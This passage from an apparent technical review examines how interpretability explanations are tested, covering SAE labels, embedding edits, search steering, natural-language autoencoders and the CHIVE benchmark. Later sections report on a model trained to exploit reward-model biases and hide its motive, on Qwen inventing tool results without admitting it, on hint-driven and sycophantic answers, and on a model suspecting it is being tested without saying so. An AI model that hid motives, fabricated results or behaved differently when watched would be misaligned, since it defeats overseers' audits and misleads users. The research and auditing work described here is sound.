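A model that ignores the label can get an F1 of 0.5 by choosing all 12 sentences, which gives P = 1/3 and R = 1. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the label is specific enough. "Sentences about animals" would probably do just as well for the cat feature, unless one of the eight random sentences mentioned another animal. Pochinkov and Darmawan warn that a high score mainly shows self-consistency, because one model both wrote and graded the labels. Like other label scores, F1 can't show whether removing the cat feature would remove the cat from the decoded text.

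*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher label scores for features of text embeddings than for features of language model activations. Embeddings may therefore be easier to describe, but a higher label score is still the same kind of evidence.

Linear probes can read fairly abstract properties from SONAR's vectors. They distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled versions with 93% accuracy, and the direction learned from English also works for other languages. They distinguish working Python functions from faulty ones with 96% accuracy. Their accuracy is only 76% for distinguishing correct additions from incorrect ones, and below chance for subtraction and multiplication. The experiments were small and didn't include edits to the vectors, so we don't know whether the decoder uses the grammaticality direction.

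Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, looked at the token vectors that an encoder averages. For a small encoder called MiniLM, they learned a dictionary of 64 directions, some of which respond mainly to adjectives or numerals. Because averaging is linear, the sentence vector s is approximately a sum of the same directions dₖ, each multiplied by its average value z̄ₖ over the tokens. They define the contribution of direction k as

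aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

By this measure, nouns, verbs and proper nouns contribute most. If the dictionary rebuilds s exactly, the contributions add up to the squared length of s. They therefore describe how the vector is put together, but not how a search engine uses it. The contribution to the similarity with another text's vector u would depend on z̄ₖ (dₖ · u), which can be small even when aₖ is large. Although the title includes the word "mechanistic", the evidence comes from probes, reconstruction and these contribution calculations, and none of it comes from edits.

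### Edits that change the decoded text

Researchers edited text vectors and decoded the results before they used SAEs for this. *Educating Text Autoencoders* (2019) describes a "tense vector", the average vector of 100 past-tense sentences minus the average vector of 100 present-tense ones. Adding it to a sentence's vector, or subtracting it, was supposed to change the tense of the decoded sentence. The researchers scored the results automatically, using a parser to identify the main verb and its tense. Some of the autoencoders they compared failed to change the tense, and others changed the meaning as well. Since the two groups of sentences were not matched pairs, the tense vector could also have included other differences between them.

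SONAR seems to have a counterpart to coordinate 1 of the toy encoder. In a test with about 300 sentences, the vectors of English sentences differed from those of their Spanish translations by a small, nearly constant shift. Adding the average shift to an English sentence's vector moved it almost exactly onto the Spanish one, but the decoded text stayed the same. So the vector encodes the source language, but the decoder apparently doesn't use it, at least for these two languages and fairly short texts.

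Other edits to SONAR's vectors change more than intended. One edit, meant to change only the fourth word, added the difference between the vectors of two strings, one with "cat" in fourth place and one with "dog" there. It turned "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". When both strings used to compute the difference began with "dog", only the second "dog" changed. Another edit, meant to replace "bit" with "apple", produced "likes" instead, presumably because the decoder strongly favors a verb in that position. An edit can therefore fail because of the decoder, even if it changes the right part of the vector. These are only a few examples, and the discussion of the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* reports that attempts at similar arithmetic with SONAR mostly failed.

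SAE features provide ready-made directions for such edits. Contra, a family of small text autoencoders based on Google's T5 model, has a feature for nautical terms and situations. Adding its direction to the vector of a passage about software research brought in sailors and ships, but also lost much of the original wording. Changing the feature's value inside the SAE, with the reconstruction error added back, preserved more of the wording. A third method preserved even more by adjusting the edited vector step by step until all of the SAE's features, including those meant to stay the same, were close to their intended values. The examples are hand-picked and include no success rates or random edits for comparison, so they show what such edits can do but not how reliable they are.

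### A full test for tense

A stronger test would count successes and side effects on many sentences, with controls. The following illustration uses entirely invented results to show how this could work for SONAR.

Suppose an SAE feature has the label "past tense", and the claim is that SONAR's decoder takes the tense from it. Researchers could test this as follows:

1. Write 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in tense, such as "Maria sells 12 boats in Lisbon" and "Maria sold 12 boats in Lisbon". Leave out words like "yesterday", which would conflict with the new tense.
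2. Encode all 200 sentences and record the feature's value for each. If the value is about the same in both tenses, the claim has already failed.
3. Give each sentence the value z_partner from the other sentence in its pair, h′ = h + (z_partner − z)d, where z is its own value and d is the feature's direction. This form leaves the reconstruction error in place.
4. Decode h′ into English, and check the tense, the name, the number and the topic.
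5. Do the same for the unedited vector h, and for h plus a random vector as long as the edit.

| Vector given to the decoder | Tense changed | Name kept | Number kept | Topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1% | 94% | 90% | 99% |
| Random edit of equal length | 2% | 93% | 89% | 99% |
| Edited tense feature | 71% | 90% | 88% | 98% |

The tense column shows the results of the cause test, and the other three show the results of the isolation test. The decoder kept 90% of the names with the edit and 94% without it, so the edit accounts for a loss of about 4 percentage points. With 200 sentences, that loss could be due to chance. Checking whether each sentence keeps its name with and without the edit would give a more precise answer.

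The random edit rules out that any edit of this size changes the tense. A stronger control would shuffle the tense labels, choose a feature by the same procedure, and edit that feature. The size of the edit also matters, because in informal tests reported with the *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, SONAR's output began to break down when random noise was about half as long as the vector. If the tense changes only after an edit that large, the result is little evidence of how the decoder normally works.

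The 71% should also be split by direction. It could be an average of 95% for turning present into past and 47% for the reverse. In that case, raising the feature would be enough to produce the past tense, but lowering it would often fail to remove the past tense, perhaps because the vector holds another copy of the tense information.

Pairs of sentences that differ only in tense make the isolation test too easy. Swapping the entire vector within a pair would change the tense and keep the name, number and topic, but it would not show where the vector encodes tense. Such pairs can also hide a feature that responds to the name "Maria" as well as to tense. Both sentences contain that name, so its effect on the feature's value cancels and the edit does no visible harm. A stricter test takes the value from an unrelated sentence, such as "Kofi repaired three radios". If the feature also carries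 names, this edit is more likely to damage "Maria".

The researchers could also decode the edited vectors into Spanish. If the feature represents tense, the Spanish verbs should change too. If only the English verbs change, the label "tense" is too broad.

### When the reader is a similarity measure

In a search engine, the reader compares a query's vector with the vectors of stored texts, and its output is a ranking. Let q be the query's vector and u the vector of a stored text, scaled to length 1. Adding δ times a feature direction f to the query changes its product with u:

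(q + δf) · u = q · u + δ (f · u)

Cosine similarity also divides by the query's new length, but that length is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A text therefore moves up or down according to how far its vector points along f.

Nearly every direction along which texts differ has some effect on similarity, as coordinate 1 of the toy encoder does. An edit that changes the ranking is therefore weaker evidence than one that changes the decoded tense. The test has to measure how much the feature affects the ranking and check whether the texts that change rank are the ones its label predicts.

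Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, removed individual features from query embeddings produced by the search encoder E5. Their sparse autoencoder explained 92.6% of the variance in the embeddings. One query was about someone breaking the record for the longest jump at the Olympic trials. When they set a feature labeled "jumping activities" to zero, sentences about records in other sports entered the top five results, though a sentence about the long jumper Mike Powell stayed fourth. For another query, removing an "industrial safety" feature moved the top result down to ninth.

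These case studies don't compare their edits with random ones, and small changes can reorder ranked lists like these. The top five results for the jump query had similarities between 0.8436 and 0.8483, and three of the four gaps between neighbors were smaller than 0.001. In E5's 1,024-dimensional space, a random edit a tenth as long as the query's vector typically changes the gap between two texts' similarities to the query by about 0.002, if the texts have a similarity of 0.85 to each other. A fall from first to ninth place may well be more than a random edit would cause, but confirming that requires a control with random edits.

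The edited query was built from the SAE's reconstruction, which leaves out the reconstruction error, so some of the change in ranking may come from that omission rather than from the edit. Comparing its ranking with that of the reconstructed but unedited query would control for this, as the unedited pass through SONAR does.

Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, measured how rebuilding the vectors with an SAE affects search. They used the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. With their best SAE, this score fell from 0.361 to 0.346 on the collection they trained on, and from 0.370 to 0.341 on other collections.

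They then edited the relevant documents by raising whichever feature was most active in the query. With the strongest edits, the mean reciprocal rank reached a perfect 1.0. But raising a feature that the query already has makes a document more similar to the query whatever the feature stands for, so this result doesn't test the labels. A separate example tests them on a small scale. For a query about the purpose of a university education, raising the query's feature for jobs increased the number of job-related results in the top five from two to three, and raising its feature for learning increased the number of learning-related results from three to five.

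Kang and colleagues' edits show that changing a feature changes the search ranking, which is stronger evidence than they suggest by calling the relationship between features and search results correlational. The term is fair for the features' labels, though, because a few examples can't show that a label reliably predicts the change.

*Xetrieval* (2026) uses a better control. It erases a set of features from a document's vector, or keeps only those features, and measures the document's similarity to the query. The tested features are active in both the document and the query, while the control features are active in the document but not shared with the query. On average, editing the control features had the opposite effect on the similarity score. The result therefore depends on which features the researchers edit, but not on the features' labels, because shared features tend to raise similarity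 whatever they are called.

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the labels more directly. They trained SAEs on vectors of astronomy and computer science abstracts. For 50 search queries from each field, they set one active feature to zero and raised one inactive feature. A language model then compared the top ten papers before and after the edit and had to pick the edited features from five labels. Guessing would be right about a fifth of the time, and the model should do no better than that when the edits are along random directions.

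They compared these edits with a language model's rewrites of the query. When the new query's vector had a similarity of 0.75 to the original, the judge was about 20% more accurate for the feature edits. In *Steering semantic search with interpretable features from sparse autoencoders*, Ye, O'Neill and colleagues report an advantage of about 10% for queries equally close to the original. The test used only features whose labels had already scored very well, so it doesn't show how accurate a typical label is. Similarity to the original query is also only a rough check on side effects, because it limits the total change but doesn't show which other properties changed.

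To make the tense test more specific, researchers could put the past- and present-tense versions of every sentence into a collection and search it with "Maria sold 12 boats in Lisbon". They would then change the query's tense feature to its present-tense value. For the cause test, they would check whether present-tense versions move up relative to their past-tense partners, as they should. For isolation, they would check whether the past-tense sentences stay in the same order among themselves, since a change of tense shouldn't affect whether a sentence about Maria's boats ranks above one about Kofi's radios.

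Whether a feature passes this test could depend on which component uses the vector. For example, training an encoder to place paraphrases close together may leave tense with very little weight in the similarity score, even if a decoder can still recover tense from the vector.

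## Tasks that cannot be solved without the mechanism

Another way to grade an explanation is to give it to a solver who is answering a question about the model, and see whether the answers improve. The solver can be a person, but in recent studies it is usually another language model. This test suits plain-English explanations, which are hard to turn into a precise edit to the model. Its weakness is that solvers can often find the answer without using the explanation.

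### What makes a task require the mechanism

Anyone who knows English can predict that the toy encoder's reader will write "are" after "The dogs". A solver who has an explanation of the encoder and predicts this correctly has given us no evidence that the explanation is right. A task requires the mechanism if it meets three conditions:

1. A strong solver that sees only the texts and the model's outputs does badly.
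2. The same solver does well when it also has the explanation.
3. A false explanation of the same length doesn't help.

We can turn the toy encoder into such a task by asking a solver to predict the verb after a swap. Someone picks coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 at random and replaces its value with the value from a sentence with the other grammatical number. The sentences and their normal verbs don't show which coordinate the reader uses, so a solver without an explanation can expect to get 50% right. It gets 100% if it is given the explanation "the reader takes the number from coordinate 2", and 0% if the explanation names coordinate 1 instead.

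The third condition, in which the solver gets a false explanation, is needed because an explanation can help without being true. It may repeat a useful part of the text or make the solver think longer. Suppose a solver scores 60% from the text alone, 75% with the real explanation and 73% with a false one. The real explanation adds 15 points, but only 2 of them depend on its being true. The false explanation has to be plausible, since a solver will ignore one that is obviously about a different text. The fairest false explanation probably reverses the causal claim and keeps everything else the same.

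### How answers leak

Sometimes a solver can infer the answer from the question alone, without knowing the mechanism. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's opinion, and asked a solver whether the model's answer would change without the hint. The hints pointed at random options, including the right one. A model that answers correctly would often have done so without a hint, so a solver who knows the subject has an advantage. Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript, recognized 75% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Karvonen and colleagues think this advantage probably contributed to the result.

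An explanation can also leak the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA that describes 12 consecutive activations instead of one. Its explanations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA, so a solver given only these explanations still sees part of the text. Bazzani and Mossing saw no sign that this distorted their own tests much, but comparing this solver with one who has the text would detect the problem directly.

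In other cases, the answer is easy to guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behavior and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For each behavior, each model included the reported cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

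The NLA could still have been useful in those investigations, because someone with the right guess on a list still has to work out which guess is right. The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the causes, which may have shaped the wording. But the four cases are weak evidence that an NLA can find causes nobody would otherwise have thought of.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Karvonen and colleagues' main test uses behavior that nobody planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), published in August 2026, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's answers and tests possible causes by editing the prompt:

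1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. For the main tests, the team used 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single answer.
3. An Opus agent runs about 10 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt and gets 30 new answers, and another model uses the fixed question to count how often the behavior occurs.
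4. A judge grades how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B misread the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described max as the top of the range in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the two parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Removing the surrounding code made hardly any difference. Gemma apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

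Karvonen and colleagues use measured results as the answer key, because the agent's explanations may be incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit changes the frequency of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims aren't obviously wrong, because the agent had chosen to try each of these edits. The team removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they could not reproduce, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

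The solver, Claude Opus 4.8, gets the transcript and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline solver has nothing else. The other solvers can make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The solver chooses a stretch of the transcript and asks a question about it.
- An NLA, which describes the activations at up to 32 tokens per call.
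- An SAE, which lists the 15 most active features, with their labels, at up to 32 tokens per call.

The solver can't edit the prompt or the activations, because it could then run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result. The table gives the AUROC for the Gemma claims, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Solver | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
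|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any solver's predictions, and the NLA and the SAE made Gemini's clearly worse. The team also found no benefit when the target was Qwen3-8B or a version of it that reasons in writing before it answers. Varying the number of calls and tokens didn't help, and neither did letting another Claude model spend a night improving the instructions for each tool.

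The transcript reveals a good deal, since a solver without tools already scores about 0.81. Nobody knows how much a perfect explanation could raise that score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues didn't include a false explanation of equal length, but that control matters mainly when the real explanation helps.

### Why the tools did not help

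The solvers used the tools. With the NLA, Opus changed its answer between true and false for 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. More than 80% of these changes were toward "this edit will have no effect", so accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

A likely reason is that the tools describe concepts but rarely connect them. For a claim that X causes Y, their output almost always mentions both X and Y, but the NLA explanations explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of the 479 true claims the team examined. Weaker hints of the link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the solver's predictions raised the AUROC by only 0.001, so the solver could mostly have found the same hints in the transcript.

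In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied this name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. xQc is a famous streamer, and the NLA explanations at that point mentioned many famous streamers, so the solver concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, the solver had leaned slightly toward the right answer.

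The NLA did better with a question about which small model to use for a chatbot. Gemma recommended MiniLM, an encoder that can't write text. The solver with only the transcript was undecided whether Gemma would change its recommendation if reminded that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the NLA explanations mentioned the difference between models that encode text and models that write it, so the solver that also had the explanations correctly inferred that the reminder would have no effect.

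The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behavior. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations. For instance, if a model has learned to hide the word "moon", the auditor can look for a concept that appears in the activations but not in the conversation. But the cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, along with many other possible causes. Success on planted behavior may therefore be weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary mistakes.

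These claims are all about how prompts affect answers rather than the steps inside the model, so CHIVE can't show that the tools' descriptions are false. It also left out tools that trace connections between parts of a model, which might provide the missing causal links.

### Hidden knowledge, hints and fabrication

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published three tests designed specifically for NLAs, all using Qwen3-8B.

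The latent-knowledge test uses facts that the model picks up from a text but can't report well when asked. The facts are a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and an English learner's native language. Bazzani and Mossing removed texts that state or directly imply the answer. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 wordings, once with the text and once with only NLA explanations of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

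This is a clear gain, but only for a weak solver. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the test fails the first condition if Opus is the solver. Bazzani and Mossing therefore recommend choosing new facts for stronger models. The gain might also come partly from the NLA's training, which starts from descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Qwen might have become better at reporting these facts if it had learned to write the same descriptions from the text. Either way, the test shows only that the information is present and can't establish whether Qwen uses it.

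The hint-influence test measures how well an explanation can be used to tell whether a hint caused Qwen's answer. Qwen receives 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. Bazzani and Mossing select cases where Qwen chooses the marked wrong answer, then remove the hint and ask again. The hint influenced the original answer if Qwen now answers correctly, but not if Qwen gives the same wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.8 reads an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square, along with 48 labeled examples, and estimates the probability that the hint influenced the answer.

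In a similar test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the solver had to judge whether the marks pointed to correct answers, which someone who knows the answers can do by reading the questions. That check can't separate the two groups in the new test, because in both groups the square marks a wrong option and Qwen chooses it. The groups differ in what Qwen would have done without the square. Bazzani and Mossing also matched the groups on difficulty, because otherwise a solver could guess that Qwen would have failed the hardest questions anyway. The new test therefore comes closer to requiring the mechanism than a question about the text does.

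In the fabrication test, Qwen has to look up a fact, a citation or a status with a broken tool. Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it reliably invented the missing information and didn't admit it. They then checked whether NLA explanations of the invented part contained phrases such as "mock license records". This check falsely flagged only about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts. A reader of the transcript could also notice that the tool had failed, so the test is useful as evidence about whether Qwen's activations register the invention. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing don't use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

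### Scores that fall while reconstruction improves

Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 NLAs, made with four training recipes, through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. All measured scores improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, scores for finding a hidden word and for detecting a concept added to the activations mostly kept rising. Scores for hint influence and blogger age stayed about the same. Scores for a book's period and for describing how Qwen solved a math problem fell, even though reconstruction was still improving.

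A description of a book's period may take up space that could go to words that help rebuild the vector more accurately. The math score needs some caution, because the judge sees the problem and accepts any plausible method, so an NLA could do well by naming common techniques. Still, selecting the NLA with the best reconstruction score would have meant getting one that was worse at these two tasks than an earlier version.

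Bazzani and Mossing changed the NLA's training by giving it activations from several layers and earlier tokens, and by briefly rewarding it for true claims. Most scores rose, but not those for hint influence and blogger age. They suggest that activations may hold little information about what the model would have done under other circumstances, so an NLA may already report all the information available. They cite CHIVE's negative result as support.

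There are other possible explanations. The NLA reads the activation at the last square, before Qwen has answered, and Qwen's choice may depend on computation at later tokens. The activations might also contain the relevant information in a form that current tools can't put into words, as Karvonen and colleagues suggest for their own result.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) gives some reason to think more information is available. It trains Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate role called the observer, partly on questions made with CHIVE's method. One test is whether the model changed its moral judgment to agree with the user, which again depends on what it would have said otherwise. On five held-out tests, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for a stronger model that read only the transcript and 0.796 for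 an activation oracle.

Two other models trained on the same data about Qwen reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the model's weights helps. But Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own and each other's behavior. The two studies used different models, data and test questions, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. The observer also has the whole conversation and can do new computation on it, so its success doesn't show that the information is present in any single activation.

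### Auditing a model with a planted motive

Audits of deliberately misaligned models are closer to how people might use an explanation in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from an auditing game that Anthropic had run with four teams of researchers.

The model's developers trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as preferences for recipes with chocolate and for answers that don't recommend seeing a doctor. The developers then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to hide the reason. Its odd habits therefore all serve one objective, which is to do whatever its training suggests a reward model will score highly.

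The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different sets of tools. It succeeded if its report established that the model knew its habits matched documented flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, according to Anthropic, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE found features for particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive that connects them.

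The NLA gave no benefit when auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. In earlier work, SAEs similarly helped only if their training data included the fictional documents, so they may have served as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

Without the data, the task meets the first condition well, since auditors with other tools almost never won. It only partly meets the second, because auditors with an NLA still failed more than 80% of the time. Whether it meets the third is uncertain. The NLA's verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights had also learned about the fictional study. It might mention reward-model flaws because of those weights, whatever activation it receives. NLAs for a later layer didn't mention them, which suggests that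 the activation matters. Feeding activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same NLA would be a more direct check.

The grading also matters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended an earlier rubric to credit evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old one undervalued. An NLA explanation that calls a habit a "known reward model bias" can now supply the evidence needed to win. That is reasonable when the model really has the motive, but it favors a tool that writes such sentences over one that lists features. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found.

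### Practical tasks for sparse autoencoders

SAEs have a wider set of tests. In 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released SAEBench, a benchmark that combines eight measures, several of which are also used in other work.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text with the rebuilt vectors, for a given number of active features |
| Automated label score | Whether a feature's label predicts where it is active |
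| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its role |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few features predict a property |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing features can correct a biased classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the features for one class affects only the classifier for that class |
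| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous knowledge but keeps the rest |

The score for spurious correlation removal compares a gender-biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data before and after researchers remove the features linked to gender:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 95%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6.

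For unlearning, researchers pick features that are active on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on ordinary texts, and set them to a negative value whenever they activate. The model should then do worse on questions about biological weapons and about as well as before on general-knowledge questions. Like RAVEL's isolation test, the general-knowledge questions check that the edit leaves other knowledge intact, since breaking the whole model would also remove the dangerous knowledge.

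SAEBench compared more than 200 SAEs of eight designs. Better scores on the usual proxies, such as reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably lead to better performance on the practical tasks. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on the proxies but clearly better on the measures of how well features separate concepts, and this advantage grew with dictionary size.

The practical tasks have weaknesses too, such as the one Chanin found in spurious correlation removal. The two editing tasks also don't need the features' labels, because researchers choose features by their effect on the classifier or by the texts that activate them. A good score shows that an SAE provides useful parts to edit, but all of those parts' labels could still be wrong.

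### Whether usefulness is evidence of truth

Many researchers now choose their work by its practical value. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that a model doesn't mention and finding its causes. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk on that change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended measuring progress on proxy tasks that researchers can test with experiments.

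This approach is useful because it can show researchers that they are wrong. An explanation can sound convincing and score well on reconstruction for years, but a test like CHIVE can show in one experiment that it doesn't help anyone predict the model. The baseline has to be what people would otherwise do, such as reading the transcript, which often works better than expected.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal of full understanding, arguing that progress toward it has continued and that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is really going on. Neither position requires usefulness and truth to be the same thing. Lindsey's announcement is about what to work on, and doesn't claim that a useful explanation must be correct.

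An explanation can help a solver even if it is partly false. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, the explanations improved the predictions of weak solvers but worsened those of strong ones, because they included confident details that were often false. Testing only weak solvers would have made the explanations look successful. A tool can also be useful without explaining anything, as with the observer trained on Qwen3.6-27B, where a single probability can be enough to flag a suspicious answer. A true explanation, meanwhile, may add nothing, for instance if the transcript already makes the cause obvious.

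Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't mention it. Anthropic reports such signs on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Nobody can observe the model's suspicion directly, so the team changed things that should affect it. They rewrote eleven benchmarks to look more realistic, and on each one, signs of suspicion appeared in the NLA's output as often as before or less often.

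Rewriting a prompt changes its text, and another Claude model that read the prompts also often judged the new versions more realistic. An NLA that described only the style of the text could therefore produce the same result. The team's activation experiments are harder to explain this way. They kept the prompts the same and added a direction that represents being tested to Opus's activations, or subtracted it. On all six benchmarks they tried at a moderate strength, adding the direction increased the signs of suspicion and subtracting it reduced them. This supports the claim that the NLA detects something in the activations related to being tested, but it doesn't show that the suspicion changes what Opus does.

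A false explanation may be good enough for a monitor that only decides which conversations a person should read, as long as it leads the monitor to flag the right ones. But Lindsey's list of practical work also includes finding the root causes of incidents and explaining them to the public. If an investigator blames the wrong training data, removing that data won't fix the behavior, even if the tool helped find the suspicious conversation.

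## Combining several criteria into one score

An explanation can have a reconstruction score, a probe or label score, an intervention score and sometimes a score on a practical task. These scores often rank two explanations differently. Combining them into one composite score gives a single ranking, but that ranking depends on the formula.

In an invented example, explanation P scores 0.95 on reconstruction, 0.95 on probing and 0.05 on intervention, while explanation Q scores 0.60 on all three. P resembles the false explanation of the toy encoder, in which coordinate 1 predicts the number perfectly and helps rebuild every vector but does not affect the verb.

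### Choosing the criteria

The choice of criteria should depend on the claim being tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes probing as associational evidence and activation patching as interventional evidence. If the claim is that the reader takes the number from a certain part of the vector, only the intervention score tests it. The other scores can still help, for example as a first screen that takes little compute.

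One intervention score may not be enough. An edit with an average effect of 50% could work completely on half of the texts or half work on all of them. Barez and colleagues list a separate measure, behavioral coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds a chosen minimum.

Combining unlike criteria can also hide why a score changed. For instance, the confabulation index for NLAs rose during training mostly because the writing got worse, not because more claims were false.

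### Putting the scores on one scale

An FVE of 0.60 means that an explanation accounts for much of the vector. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.60 may mean nothing, if swapping a random subspace also gets 0.60. Researchers can make such scores comparable by rescaling each one so that the floor baseline f becomes 0 and a ceiling c becomes 1:

s′ = (s − f) / (c − f)

This step can reverse a ranking. Suppose explanations A and B have the scores below, and a random subspace gets an IIA of 0.50. The floor for reconstruction is already 0, and both ceilings are 1.

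| | Reconstruction | IIA | Mean | IIA above the floor | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.47 |

B leads until the floor is subtracted, because the raw IIA gives it 0.50 for something a random edit also achieves.

The score also depends on the choice of floor. For loss recovered, Barez and colleagues allow replacing the activation with zeros, its average, or noise with the same statistics. In the earlier example, which used zeros as the floor, an SAE raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.24 and recovered 97.6%. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 5.0, the same SAE recovers 92% with that floor.

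The score also depends on the ceiling, which is the effect that counts as a perfect result. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) divides the effect of swapping a subspace by the effect of swapping the whole activation. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) measures how much of the model's normal behavior a patch restores after the input has been corrupted. If swapping the whole activation restores only half of that behavior, a subspace that does equally well scores 1 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second.

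Some composites take the floor and ceiling from the competitors instead. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026), which rates how efficiently organizations spend money on AI, gives the best performer on each criterion a 1 and the worst a 0. This method, called min-max scaling, makes every score depend on what else is in the comparison. With only P and Q, P gets 1, 1 and 0 on reconstruction, probing and intervention, and Q gets 0, 0 and 1, so P wins by 0.67 to 0.33. Adding a useless explanation that scores 0 on reconstruction, 0 on probing and 0.05 on intervention raises Q's reconstruction and probing scores from 0 to 0.63. Q then wins by 0.75 to 0.67, although nothing about P or Q has changed. A floor from a random edit or an untrained network avoids this problem.

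### Weights and overlapping criteria

With equal weights, P has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.65 to 0.60. If the intervention score has weight w and the other two share the rest, P's score is 0.95 − 0.90w, which falls below 0.60 once w exceeds 0.39. Raising the weight from 33% to 40% therefore reverses the ranking, although there is no principled reason to choose one weight over the other.

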